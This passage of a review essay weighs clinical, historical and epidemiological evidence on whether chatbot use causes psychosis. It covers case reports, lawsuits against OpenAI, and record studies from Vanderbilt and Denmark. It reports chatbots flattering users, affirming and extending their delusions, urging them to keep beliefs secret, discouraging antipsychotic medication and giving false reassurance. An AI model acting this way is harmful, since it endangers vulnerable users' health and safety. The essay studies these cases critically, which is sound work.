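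Much of the evidence for pathoplastic influence comes from comparisons between cultures. Fellner, in *Universal und doch kulturspezifisch*, summarises research that found similar core symptoms and rates of schizophrenia in every culture studied, but different delusions. The claim about rates is too simple, because migrants develop psychosis much more often than non-migrants, but the differences in content are clear. In *The content of delusions in a sample of South African Xhosa people*, 118 patients with schizophrenia believed something was controlling their thoughts. About 36% of them blamed a spirit or other external force, and only 7% blamed television or radio.

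### What hospital records show

Škodlar, Dernovšek and Kocmur (2008), in *Psychopathology of Schizophrenia in Ljubljana (Slovenia) From 1881 To 2000*, randomly sampled 120 records of patients admitted with schizophrenia for the first time, ten from each decade. Delusions with technical themes and delusions of outside influence and control both became more common after radio spread in the 1920s and television in the 1950s. The paper's discussion, quoted in Mind Hacks' *In the age of paranoia, my MTV wants me* (2008), describes a much sharper increase with television than with radio.

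Ten records per decade is a small sample, and doctors' habits were also changing. The German psychiatrist Kurt Schneider had listed "first-rank" symptoms that he considered characteristic of schizophrenia, including the feeling of being controlled from outside. These symptoms became much more common in the Ljubljana records once his ideas spread in the 1950s. Television came to Slovenia in the same decade, so its effect can't be separated in these records from the effect of psychiatrists having a new reason to ask about outside control. Schneider's list is a weaker explanation for the increase in technical themes, because it does not mention machines.

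*Delusion content across the 20th century in an American psychiatric hospital* (Cannon and Kramer, 2012) found less change in the records of 102 patients discharged from a Pennsylvania hospital between 1913 and 1999. The patients' fears reflected current events, from Germans during the Second World War to Communists during the Cold War. Twelve patients, most of them after 1950, believed that someone was spying on them, and general persecutory delusions also became more common. No other kind of content differed between the two halves of the century. Bokhari and colleagues cite the study as evidence that technology themes increased across the century, but this comparison does not support so broad a claim.

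The best modern figures come from *'The algorithm is hacked'* (Burns, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed the notes of 228 adults who attended an intensive outpatient programme for psychosis in Los Angeles between December 2016 and May 2024. Of the 201 who had delusions, 104 (51.7%) mentioned the internet or another new technology when describing them. Forty thought that someone had hacked their phone, computer or wifi, 21 believed in hidden cameras, microphones or similar devices, and 11 thought that their life was a staged show, as in the film *The Truman Show*. One woman became afraid when the Twitter app changed its name to X.

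The odds of having a technology delusion rose by about 15% with each later year of admission (95% confidence interval 1 to 31%), which would double them in five years. The lower end of that range is close to no change. Burns and colleagues also acknowledge that staff may have asked about technology more often in later years. Their paper gives two different counts of patients with technology delusions, 77 in its table of patient characteristics and 104 in the text. Chatbots are unlikely to explain much of the rise, because most of the study period came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

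All three studies began with people who were already patients, and 94.3% of those in Los Angeles had been in a psychiatric hospital at least once. The studies measured what proportion of patients had delusions about a given subject, which could rise whether or not the technology had made anyone ill. To find out whether a technology causes psychosis, researchers would have to count new cases in a population before and after it arrived. The studies therefore provide good evidence that technology changes the content of delusions, but almost no evidence about whether it causes them.

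Bokhari and colleagues see a risk of circular reasoning in the pathoplastic account as well, because any new technological theme can be taken to confirm it. They suggest that researchers predict which themes will appear and disappear with which technologies, but nobody has yet done so.

Some psychiatrists think technology affects more than the subject of a delusion. Hirjak and Fuchs argued in 2010 that modern devices suit the experience of schizophrenia unusually well, because their workings are hidden, they act at a distance and they easily produce illusions of sight and sound. Someone who feels that their thoughts are not their own may find a transmitter a more convincing explanation than a demon. If so, technology could make a delusion stronger or harder to give up, but the strange experience the person is trying to explain would still have come first.

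### Psychosis that began online

By 2005 doctors had published about 16 cases of delusions related to the internet. *Ever-present threats from information technology* (Mason et al., 2014) notes that almost all the patients in such reports were relatively unfamiliar with the technology. Heavy use is therefore unlikely to have caused most of those cases, although technology may be more frightening to people who don't know how it works.

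Bell, Grech and colleagues (2005), in *‘Internet Delusions’*, made a stronger claim based on four patients referred by local psychiatrists. They concluded that the internet had played a part in the origin of one patient's delusion, and that knowledge of the internet had limited the type of delusion in two others. The fourth patient and a therapist used the internet together to test the belief, and the delusion resolved. Mind Hacks' *internet delusions* (2005) describes one of the four, a woman who began to have paranoid thoughts and then used a search engine to investigate an ingredient listed on a chewing gum packet. The search could therefore have strengthened her paranoia but could not have started it.

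Three cases from Israel resemble the recent reports about chatbots more closely. *Internet-related psychosis* (Nitzan, Shoshan and colleagues, 2011) describes patients whose psychotic symptoms first appeared while they were immersed in online conversation. None had a history of major psychiatric disorder, though the paper's wording does not rule out a milder one. They described an unusually intense relationship with a stranger, distrust of that person's aims and identity, and a blurred boundary between themselves and others. They had little experience with computers and struggled to interpret what they read. According to Bokhari and colleagues, loneliness or a recent loss was also common to them.

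Nitzan and colleagues concluded only that features of online communication "might contribute" to psychotic experiences. Three cases without a comparison group cannot support a much stronger conclusion. Loneliness and loss are themselves associated with psychosis, and a troubled relationship can be stressful whether it takes place online or by letter. The illness may also have come first, since someone in the early stages of psychosis may find extraordinary meaning in a stranger's messages. Still, these patients had a new illness, and the suspected contributor was their online conversation. Most earlier reports described patients' beliefs about a technology, which they sometimes had not used.

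*Facebook loves* (2014) describes three patients in Turkey who developed depression or psychosis during online romances. The same year, Jan Kalbitzer and colleagues in Berlin published "Twitter psychosis", a case report on a young woman who became psychotic while using Twitter excessively. They proposed that Twitter could induce psychosis, but only in predisposed users, and their evidence was one patient whose heavy use coincided with the onset.

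### Communities that confirm a delusion

The internet also allows people with similar delusions to find each other. For *‘Mind Control’ Experiences on the Internet*, Bell, Maiden and colleagues (2006) collected ten websites by people who said someone was controlling their minds. One blamed the Dutch government and its network of transmitters, and another blamed the Canadian police and a "telepathic amplifier". The researchers mixed these accounts with 30 others about cancer, depression or being stalked, and gave them all to three psychiatrists who did not know the purpose of the study. All three judged every mind-control account delusional.

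The researchers then followed the links from these sites to see whether the sites formed a community. The shortest route between two sites in the resulting network averaged 1.6 links, compared with 4.5 in a random network of the same size. Known social groups, including a karate club, had averages between 1.3 and 2.4. But two sites linked to the same third site were less likely to be linked to each other than in an ordinary social group.

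The people who wrote the websites named different persecutors but often cited the same evidence, such as a scientific paper on how people hear modulated electromagnetic energy and the CIA's MKULTRA experiments. They probably arrived with their own delusions and borrowed each other's arguments. Seven of the ten mentioned contact with psychiatric services. Bell and colleagues did not establish whether they had become ill before they found the community, and left open whether its support helped its members.

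Their findings also exposed a problem with the definition of a delusion in the DSM then in use. It excluded beliefs accepted by a person's "culture or subculture", so in theory a patient could stop meeting the definition by joining a website whose members shared the belief. One possible solution is to exclude only beliefs that people absorb from a culture, and not beliefs that led them to seek out a group. A user whose chatbot agrees that he is a prophet raises a similar problem, because he no longer holds the belief alone, but he did not get it from any culture.

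Later observations also suggest that online material can strengthen an existing delusion. In UCLA Health's *Social media reinforces delusions. It’s making schizophrenia harder to treat*, a psychiatrist describes patients who became absorbed in online conspiracy theories and then did things they would not otherwise have done. Other people post videos as evidence that organised groups are following them, a belief known as "gangstalking". Bokhari and colleagues point out that these videos do not come from people with a clinical diagnosis, so they cannot show how common the delusion is among patients.

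Online contact may even pass a delusion to someone who had none. Banerjee (2025), in *Shared psychotic disorder in the digital age*, describes three young men from different cities in West Bengal who talked every day for three years in an online gaming guild. One had severe paranoia, insomnia and delusions of digital surveillance, and the other two came to share his beliefs, although their contact was entirely online. If this account is right, conversation at a distance can be enough to cause shared psychosis in people who do not live together. But the three may have become close because they were already suspicious in similar ways, and a case series cannot rule this out.

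### Where a chatbot differs

Delusions about radio and television are good precedents for delusions about chatbots. A patient who has never used ChatGPT but believes that it is monitoring her has the same kind of delusion, and there is no need to suppose that the technology made her ill.

Earlier technologies are poor precedents for a chatbot that helps to form a delusion. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, concluded from a patient's chat logs that the chatbot had helped to form her delusions, whereas television and radio are often only the "passive object" of a delusion. One of the patients in Los Angeles wrongly believed that Instagram was responding to her thoughts in real time. The same belief about a chatbot would seem more plausible, because a chatbot does respond to the thoughts that a user types.

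The better precedents for a chatbot's replies are online exchanges between people, which included intense conversations with an unseen partner and confirmation from others who shared a belief. But those people had their own beliefs and interests. For instance, people who wrote online about mind control disagreed about who was responsible for it. A chatbot has no competing theory, so its replies can follow the user's version completely. According to *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry* (2026), it can also mirror the user's mood.

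Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, call the chatbot a "Quasi-Other", meaning that the user relates to it somewhat as they would to another person. Chatbots are also easier to study than radio was, because a psychiatrist can compare the dated messages in a chat log with the first signs of illness. Nobody recorded what Tausk's patients had heard or read before they fell ill.

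## What do the documented cases in people without a history show?

Doctors have published very few detailed accounts of psychosis that began during chatbot use in someone with no psychiatric history. The clearest is of a Danish student whose psychiatrists believe he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT. In most of the other published cases, the patient already had a diagnosis or had recently been exposed to a known trigger for psychosis.

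### A student in Denmark

In early 2025 a man in his twenties was finishing his master's thesis. Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness, and he had friends, a girlfriend and a close relationship with his parents. He had used ChatGPT for everyday tasks. About three months before he entered hospital, he gave it roughly 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. He felt understood by the analysis and began writing to ChatGPT much more.

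Over the next four weeks, their exchanges developed into a story about a secret resistance movement called "the Herd", which had its roots in a force as old as the universe. The man came to believe that he belonged to this movement and could help Europe withstand new American tariffs by predicting the stock market. His family first noticed a change on a trip about eight weeks before his admission, when he was elated, unusually talkative and worried about the state of the world. He saw a psychologist a few times and seemed to improve slightly, but in the week before his admission he sped up again. He spent two days wandering the grounds of the national parliament until the security service asked him to leave. When he contacted several prominent politicians to offer his help, his family took him to hospital.

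He agreed to stay, then became agitated and tried to leave, so doctors detained him and injected him with a sedative against his will. On the fifth day, staff let him go home at his own request because they no longer considered him psychotic. He later said that he still was, and that he had known what to say. Doctors had prescribed the antipsychotic olanzapine, but he never took it. Three weeks after discharge he had no delusions, and after seven months he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

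He had been under considerable stress, and not only from the thesis. A close relative was dying, both of his parents had recently learned they were seriously ill, and a foot injury had stopped him from exercising. But the two most common confounders in chatbot cases, drug use and sleep loss, seem to be absent. He reported no drug use apart from a little alcohol, although the published list of his tests doesn't include a drug screen. His smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep on most nights, although his family thought he slept less than usual on the trip. If the watch was right, any effect ChatGPT had must have come through what he read or how it made him feel, rather than through lost sleep.

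His psychiatrist read the chat log only months after he had left hospital. He had mentioned ChatGPT when he arrived, but nobody asked him more about it. Then he read a newspaper article about chatbot delusions, which said that the paper had found no Danish cases, and he contacted the journalist. In the log, ChatGPT consistently confirmed his beliefs, connected them to events in the news and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him. He went on writing to it from the ward, and none of its replies expressed concern about his mental state. His doctors had been undecided between a brief psychotic disorder and mania until the grandiosity of his messages in the log persuaded them that it was mania.

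He began using ChatGPT intensively about a month before his family saw anything wrong, which is consistent with the chatbot having set off the episode. But the prodrome before a first mania often lasts much longer than a month, and relatives can miss the early changes. Giving a chatbot 200 pages of a diary might have been an early sign of illness, or just what a worried student would do. The published account includes no day-by-day comparison of the log with his symptoms, which would be the best way to find out.

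### Ms. A

Pierre and colleagues describe a patient they call Ms. A, who had no earlier psychosis or mania but did have a psychiatric history. She was 26 and worked in medicine. She took venlafaxine for depression and anxiety, and the stimulant methylphenidate for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. Her mother had an anxiety disorder and her grandfather had obsessive-compulsive disorder. She had worked with language models and knew how they worked, so ignorance of the technology can't explain what happened.

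She started using GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, after losing 36 hours of sleep while on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years before, and she asked whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She stayed up another night, giving the chatbot details about him and telling it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but it also listed traces of his life online and told her that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it told her that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something".

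Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking fast, and believed that ChatGPT was testing her. Her doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the venlafaxine and tried three antipsychotics. Her delusions disappeared on the third, and she went home after seven days with a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis and a note that bipolar disorder was possible.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted both earlier drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler and used it as a therapist. By then it ran on a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, she again lost sleep because of a flight, and the delusion about her brother returned. This time she also thought ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She was hospitalized, put back on the antipsychotic, and recovered within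 three days.

Ms. A's case is good evidence that a chatbot can help shape a delusion, because her doctors read the chat log. It is much weaker evidence that the chatbot set off the psychosis. She had lost a night and a half of sleep before she opened ChatGPT and was taking a stimulant, and either can cause psychotic symptoms on its own. She also told her doctors that she had long been prone to magical thinking. Her heavy use before the first episode seems to have lasted only days, so the case has little bearing on gradual persuasion over months.

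### Cases with more obvious explanations

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London whose parents brought her to hospital after a week of cold symptoms, confusion and complete insomnia. She had grandiose delusions, believed that other people could hear her thoughts, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. It had told her falsely that someone she liked returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives, its answers suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later said she used to stay up for five hours at night talking to it as a replacement for a friend.

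Her case resembles the Danish one in the length of use and the diagnosis of mania, but she had many more risk factors. She had a history of anxiety and depressive symptoms with suicidal thoughts, and mood disorders ran in her family. She was lonely, other children had bullied her, and she was under pressure at school. Around the time she fell ill, she probably had a virus and was drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. Her mania cleared within three weeks of treatment at home, but about two months after she first came to hospital she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. The chatbot could have brought on her first episode by disrupting her sleep, but the illness could equally have kept her awake and talking to the chatbot.

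The order of events is clearer for the 19-year-old described by Palaniyappan and Krishnadas. A school counsellor had treated him for social anxiety. When he was referred to a clinic for first-episode psychosis, he was already finding coded messages about a "mission" in online media, and he avoided water in case it dissolved them. His parents first reported six weeks into treatment that he was spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah. The psychosis therefore came before the heavy use they described. Noah may have prolonged his illness by encouraging him to skip doses, but it is unlikely to have started it.

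Drugs complicate two other cases. The man in his 30s who took psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine had no psychiatric or family history, so his case would have looked strong if his doctors had not asked about drugs. The transcript he gave Shah and Morrin begins after he took them. ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it also told him that he had completed the first level of enlightenment, denied that he was manic and discouraged him from taking olanzapine. He also had gambling debts and was still affected by a parent's death some years earlier.

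*Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a 41-year-old man who called the police from a hotel because he felt that "unseen forces" were targeting him for his work with AI. He had been working longer and longer hours with AI tools and hardly sleeping. But he had had a drug-induced psychosis before, and tests supported his father's report that he was using cannabis and testosterone again. Caldwell and Ho think AI probably made his symptoms worse by reducing his sleep. He refused further psychiatric care and left the next day, so nobody knows how the episode ended.

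### Psychosis from bad advice

A chatbot can also lead to psychosis without any intense conversation. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which was once used as a sedative. Three months later he arrived at a hospital in Seattle. Dolan (2025), in *His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT's health advice*, reports that he was convinced his neighbour was poisoning him and soon began to hallucinate. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) lists him in a table of published cases as having no reported psychiatric history.

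The cause of this man's psychosis is much more certain than in any of the other cases, because bromide is a known poison. According to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*, doctors once linked it to nearly a tenth of psychiatric admissions. It is uncertain whether ChatGPT suggested bromide, because his doctors could not verify what it had told him. If it did, using ChatGPT precipitated his psychosis, but the same advice on a health website could have had the same effect. The case provides no evidence about whether flattery or long conversations can make a person delusional.

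### Cases in court

The best-known people said to have had no psychiatric history are plaintiffs suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. One of them, Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old from Ontario, became convinced that he had discovered a groundbreaking mathematical theory. *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a summary by Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing him, says that he had no history of mental illness, spent more than 300 hours with ChatGPT in 21 days, and withdrew from his family and business. Fortune (2025) reports that, according to his complaint, he had used ChatGPT as a "resource tool" for more than two years before it changed without warning.

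If the figure of 300 hours is right, Brooks spent over 14 hours a day with ChatGPT, which left less than ten hours for everything else, including sleep. His lawyers don't say in their summary how much he slept, whether he used any drugs or whether a doctor diagnosed psychosis.

Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old who worked in cybersecurity, came to treat ChatGPT as his "AI brother" and believe he had found a way to travel faster than light. According to Tech Justice Law's *Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, he spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals between May and August 2025 and lost his home. That summary does not mention his earlier mental health, but Pierre and colleagues cite a newspaper article about him among the media reports of people who supposedly had no psychiatric disorder. They warn that such reports may miss a disorder that a careful clinical interview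 would have found.

All of this is allegation, and the lawyers' medical language is especially hard to rely on. In their petition to bring eight of the suits together, attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), they attribute "AI-related delusional disorder" to all eight people, including two teenagers who died by suicide. Using the same label for every client reveals little about any one of them. The petition also gives two different ages for one of the people who died.

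The public record does show how far the litigation has progressed. Brooks and Irwin both sued on 6 November 2025. On 3 February 2026 a judge granted the petition and joined twelve suits in one proceeding for efficiency, without considering whether ChatGPT had harmed anyone. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by July and that lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more. Swift expects the litigation could last years. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the team of lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

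Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits on 16 October and expects them to join the others. Two allege that ChatGPT caused psychosis. Like Ms. A, one of those two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill, had wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died. According to Fortune, OpenAI called the situations in the first suits "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. If the cases reach trial, they could produce medical records and complete chat logs, which would be more useful than either side's summary.

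### The cases side by side

The table leaves out the man with bromide poisoning. "Not stated" means the published account gives no information, not that a doctor looked and found nothing.

| Person | Earlier diagnosis | Family history | Sleep | Substances | Stress | Length of heavy use | Log read? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish man, 20s | None | None | About 8 hours a night | A little alcohol | Thesis, serious illness in family, injury | About 3 months | Yes | Well at 7 months |
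| Ms. A, 26 | Depression, anxiety, ADHD | Anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder | 36 hours lost, then a sleepless night | Prescribed stimulant and antidepressant | Brother's death 3 years before | Apparently days | Yes | Recovered, relapsed at 3 months, recovered again |
| Girl, 13 | Not stated; earlier anxiety and depressive symptoms | Mood disorder | None for a week | Energy drinks | School, rejection, bullying | Up to 3 months | Yes, by her parents | Recovered, then depression; bipolar disorder |
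| Man, 19 | Social anxiety | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Weeks, after onset | Not stated | Improved over 3 months |
| Man, 30s | None | None known | 5 hours over 6 nights | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine, alcohol | Work, debt, bereavement | About a week, after the drugs | Yes | Recovered over several weeks |
| Man, 41 | Drug-induced psychosis, anxiety | Not stated | Very little | Cannabis, testosterone, growth hormone | Quarrel with parents | Not stated | Not stated | Unknown |
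| Allan Brooks, 48 (alleged) | None | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 21 days | Not stated | Lasting harm to reputation and finances |
| Jacob Irwin, 30 (alleged) | Not stated by his lawyers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 63 days in hospital, still in therapy |

Only the Danish man had no earlier illness according to documentation, slept normally and had no reported drug use. The same might be true of Brooks, but too much of his information is missing to tell.

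### Stopping and resuming use

When doctors suspect a drug reaction, they can check whether it fades after the patient stops taking the drug and whether it returns if the patient takes the drug again. If both happen while little else changes, even a single case can be strong evidence that the drug caused the reaction.

Ms. A's chatbot use changed at the same time as her medication and sleep. As she recovered from her first episode, she was no longer immersed in ChatGPT, but she had also stopped the stimulant and started an antipsychotic, and her doctors were treating her sleep. By the time she relapsed, she was immersed in ChatGPT again, had resumed the stimulant and stopped the antipsychotic, and was losing sleep. Abesadze and colleagues summarise the relapse as a recurrence with continued AI use after she stopped her medication. This omits the stimulant and the lost sleep, so the chatbot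 looks more important than it does in the full report.

Her relapse somewhat weakens the case that the chatbot caused her psychosis. Pierre and colleagues say that the second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, so she could evidently become psychotic without it. Encouragement might still have mattered the first time, because a belief she had once held with complete conviction may have needed less support to return.

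The other cases are no more conclusive. The 19-year-old cut back his chatbot use at about the same time as he started antipsychotic injections. Doctors wrote "no ChatGPT" into the care plan for the man in his 30s. He kept improving after he stopped olanzapine, but he was also sleeping and had stopped taking psychedelics. The Danish man kept using ChatGPT in hospital while his symptoms seemed to fade, and it is unclear from the published account when he stopped, so his recovery can't be attributed to stopping.

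A case would be persuasive if the person became psychotic each time they returned to heavy chatbot use, while their sleep, medication and drug use stayed the same. Nobody could ethically arrange this, and none of these cases came close to that pattern.

### How far the cases support a causal claim

Together, the clinical cases show that a first psychosis can begin during intense chatbot use, even in someone with no known psychiatric history. The chat logs also show that chatbots affirmed and extended delusional ideas. The order of events can rule out some explanations, as it does for the 19-year-old, whose psychosis began before the chatbot use.

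When the heavy use came first, at least three explanations could produce the same chat log. Karthik Sarma, one of Ms. A's psychiatrists, describes them in López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The chatbot use may be a symptom, much as one of his patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. It may precipitate psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it may make a predisposed person ill sooner or more severely.

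Pierre and colleagues do not say that ChatGPT caused Ms. A's psychosis, and they leave open whether chatbots can induce psychosis in people who are not prone to it. They think some reported cases may simply be delusions that feature a new technology, amplified by a moral panic in the media.

The Danish psychiatrists go further and conclude that chatbot-related delusions can arise in people with little predisposition. They acknowledge that they do not know what would have happened without ChatGPT, but they agree with their patient that he would not have become ill. They base this on his lack of psychiatric history, the course of events and the content of the log. One of them had proposed in 2023 that chatbots might cause delusions, so they did not approach the case as neutral observers.

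Their conclusion is plausible, but they state it more firmly than one case supports. People with bipolar disorder often have their first manic episode in their late teens or twenties, many without an earlier diagnosis, and this man was facing serious illness in three relatives. His own certainty adds little evidence, since people who have recovered from a psychosis look for a reason, and he came forward after reading about one in an article.

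More reports of the same kind would not settle the question. Doctors publish striking cases and lawyers choose promising ones, so their cases can't show how often this happens. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* found such cases in only about 0.013% of patients with a psychosis diagnosis. Reviews can also make the evidence look larger than it is. Abesadze and colleagues refer to 35 clinical cases, but these are 35 publications, including theoretical articles and a survey of 1,004 students.

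Longer follow-up of the Danish man would help more. If he has further manic episodes without heavy chatbot use, he probably had a hidden predisposition to bipolar disorder, although ChatGPT could still have brought on the first episode. If he stays well for ten years, including through other periods of severe stress, his psychiatrists' interpretation will look considerably stronger.

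## How often does it happen, and how many of those affected had no history?

Researchers at large psychiatric services in Tennessee and Denmark searched their patients' records for harm linked to chatbots. They found 28 cases among about 216,000 patients in Tennessee and 38 among about 54,000 in Denmark. Only 11 of the Danish cases mainly involved delusions. Reports to a support group and an estimate by OpenAI give larger numbers, but they measure different things.

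### The Vanderbilt records

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and colleagues then examined the records of all 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They published the results in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026.

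An earlier version, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes the method. The researchers searched for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then discarded records that were not about AI or in which the primary diagnosis did not include psychosis. That left 73 patients. Three raters read their notes and sorted them into groups:

- 28 patients whose psychotic symptoms had become worse with chatbot use, which the study calls AI psychosis;
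- 17 who used a chatbot harmlessly, for instance to look up recipes;
- 28 who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of a chatbot.

The 28 patients in the first group make up 0.013% of everyone who received mental health care, including people with depression or anxiety, or about 1 in 7,700. If one patient in twenty had psychosis, the 28 would be about 0.26% of those with psychosis.

The count is probably too low. Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, points out that chatbot use goes unrecorded if nobody asks about it, and the Danish student's doctors did not ask for months. The search also missed anyone who went to another hospital or never sought help. Some error may run the other way, because the raters had to judge from notes whether a chatbot had made a patient worse, and some of the 28 might have got worse anyway.

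### Why a first episode does not point to the chatbot

Лищук (2026) reports in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* that 17 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis (60.7%) were in their first episode. This compares with 3 of the 17 people whose AI use was harmless (17.6%) and 8 of the 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it (28.6%). Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.006 and p = 0.03, respectively).

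The raters also classified the chatbot's role in each case, using the four-role typology. According to Лищук, they judged it an amplifier in 18 cases, the object of the delusion in six, a catalyst in three and a co-author in one. Lee gives no co-authors and one unclassified case, but the same number of catalysts. The raters therefore thought that a chatbot had set off at most three of the 17 first episodes.

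A first episode of psychosis can last for months, so chatbot use may begin partway through it. Suppose a woman begins to hear hidden messages in songs in January and starts asking a chatbot about them in March. She is still in her first episode when she turns to the chatbot, but the psychosis began two months earlier.

Sheffield thinks this order of events is common. She told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about their strange new experiences, which makes them especially vulnerable to a chatbot. On this account, the illness leads people to use the chatbot, which then makes the illness worse. People who have had psychosis before may already have an explanation for what is happening to them, or a doctor to ask.

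Differences in what hospital staff record may also explain part of the difference. Lee notes that first-episode patients have longer initial interviews, so staff are more likely to record their chatbot use. Longer interviews should also have turned up more harmless use in these patients, and only three of the harmless users were in a first episode. But a doctor looking for the cause of a new psychosis has more reason to record that a chatbot agreed with the patient than to record harmless use, such as asking for a recipe.

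Age could contribute too. The patients with AI psychosis were significantly younger than the others, with a median age of 27.5, and first episodes are most common in young adults. Doctors had also more often diagnosed them with unspecified psychosis, a diagnosis they tend to use early in an illness, before its course is clear.

The count of three catalysts is uncertain. Nobody has validated the typology clinically, and with so few cases the 95% confidence interval for the catalyst share runs from about 2% to 28%. The raters may have classed someone as previously healthy because nobody had recorded the early symptoms. They may also have classed a chatbot as an amplifier when it precipitated the psychosis, since a patient with a few faint early symptoms would not count as previously healthy.

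Patients in a first episode can still have a psychiatric history, so the number of first episodes among the 28 does not show how many had no history. The AI psychosis group had a high share of first episodes, but the three groups did not differ significantly in earlier psychiatric admissions, prescriptions for psychiatric drugs or suicide attempts. The three catalyst cases are the closest thing to a count of previously healthy people, at about 1 in 72,000 patients.

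### The Danish records

Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard did a similar search in the Central Denmark Region, whose psychiatric services cover about 1.4 million people. They searched more than ten million notes on 53,974 patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings. They got the misspellings by asking ChatGPT how people get the words wrong (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*).

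The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently and agreed on 38 patients for whom chatbot use might have been harmful. The main problem was delusions in 11, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and an eating disorder in five. Mania and several other problems were each the main problem in fewer than five patients. The researchers also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might have helped them, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

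The 11 patients with delusions are about 0.02% of the total, or 1 in 4,900. That is close to the Vanderbilt figure, but the agreement means little because the methods differed. The Danish criteria were looser, since a note counted if the chatbot had potentially contributed to the problem, including when it was only the object of a delusion. But the Danish search was narrower because it did not include "AI" or the name of any chatbot except ChatGPT.

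The Danish count is also probably too low. Staff do not routinely ask about chatbots, and the study ended in June 2025, around the time the press began to report cases. Østergaard calls the findings "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*, but stresses that they don't prove the chatbots caused any harm.

Olsen and her colleagues could not describe individual cases because they had to protect patients' privacy, so their results can't show how many of the 11 were in a first episode or had no earlier diagnosis.

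### Reports to a support group

The Human Line Project, a support group based in Montreal, collects accounts from people who believe that a chatbot harmed their mental health or a relative's. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts submitted through the group's website between August 2025 and February 2026. Affected people wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the remaining 90. Pairs of clinicians read each account and recorded which features it mentioned.

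The person had a previous mental illness in 32.4% of the accounts and a previous psychotic disorder in 5.9%. The remaining two thirds did not necessarily lack a psychiatric history, because the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about earlier diagnoses, so only 8 of those 90 accounts mentioned one. Among people writing about themselves, 52 of 95 (54.7%) had an earlier psychiatric diagnosis and 8 (8.4%) had a psychotic disorder.

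That leaves 43 people who wrote about themselves and had no earlier diagnosis on record. Not all of them had been psychotic. The clinicians found clear delusions in only 46 of the 95 first-hand accounts and 102 (55.1%) of all 185 accounts.

The clinicians also suspected a first mental illness of some kind, not necessarily psychosis, in 83 accounts (44.9%). This is the least reliable of the figures. Two clinicians reading the same account agreed on this item 74% of the time, compared with about 60% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.35 for this item and 0.52 for whether the person had delusions. A third clinician settled the disagreements, but brief accounts could still be unclear.

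The result also depended on who wrote the account. The clinicians suspected a first illness in 59% of the accounts by relatives and others, but in only 32% of the first-hand ones. Relatives may have described more severe cases. No question prompted them to mention an earlier diagnosis, so the clinicians could easily have mistaken an old illness for a new one. Only 55 of the 185 accounts (29.7%) clearly stated that a health professional had seen the person.

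These accounts are self-selected, so they can't give a rate. People who used a chatbot heavily and stayed well had no reason to fill in a form about harm. Self-selection may also inflate the share of first illnesses, because a family shocked by a healthy son's breakdown has more reason to look for an outside cause than one whose son has already relapsed twice. Someone who is still deluded may not report at all, because they may not think any harm has occurred. Morrin and colleagues present the results as an early warning signal, not as evidence of how common the problem is or what causes it.

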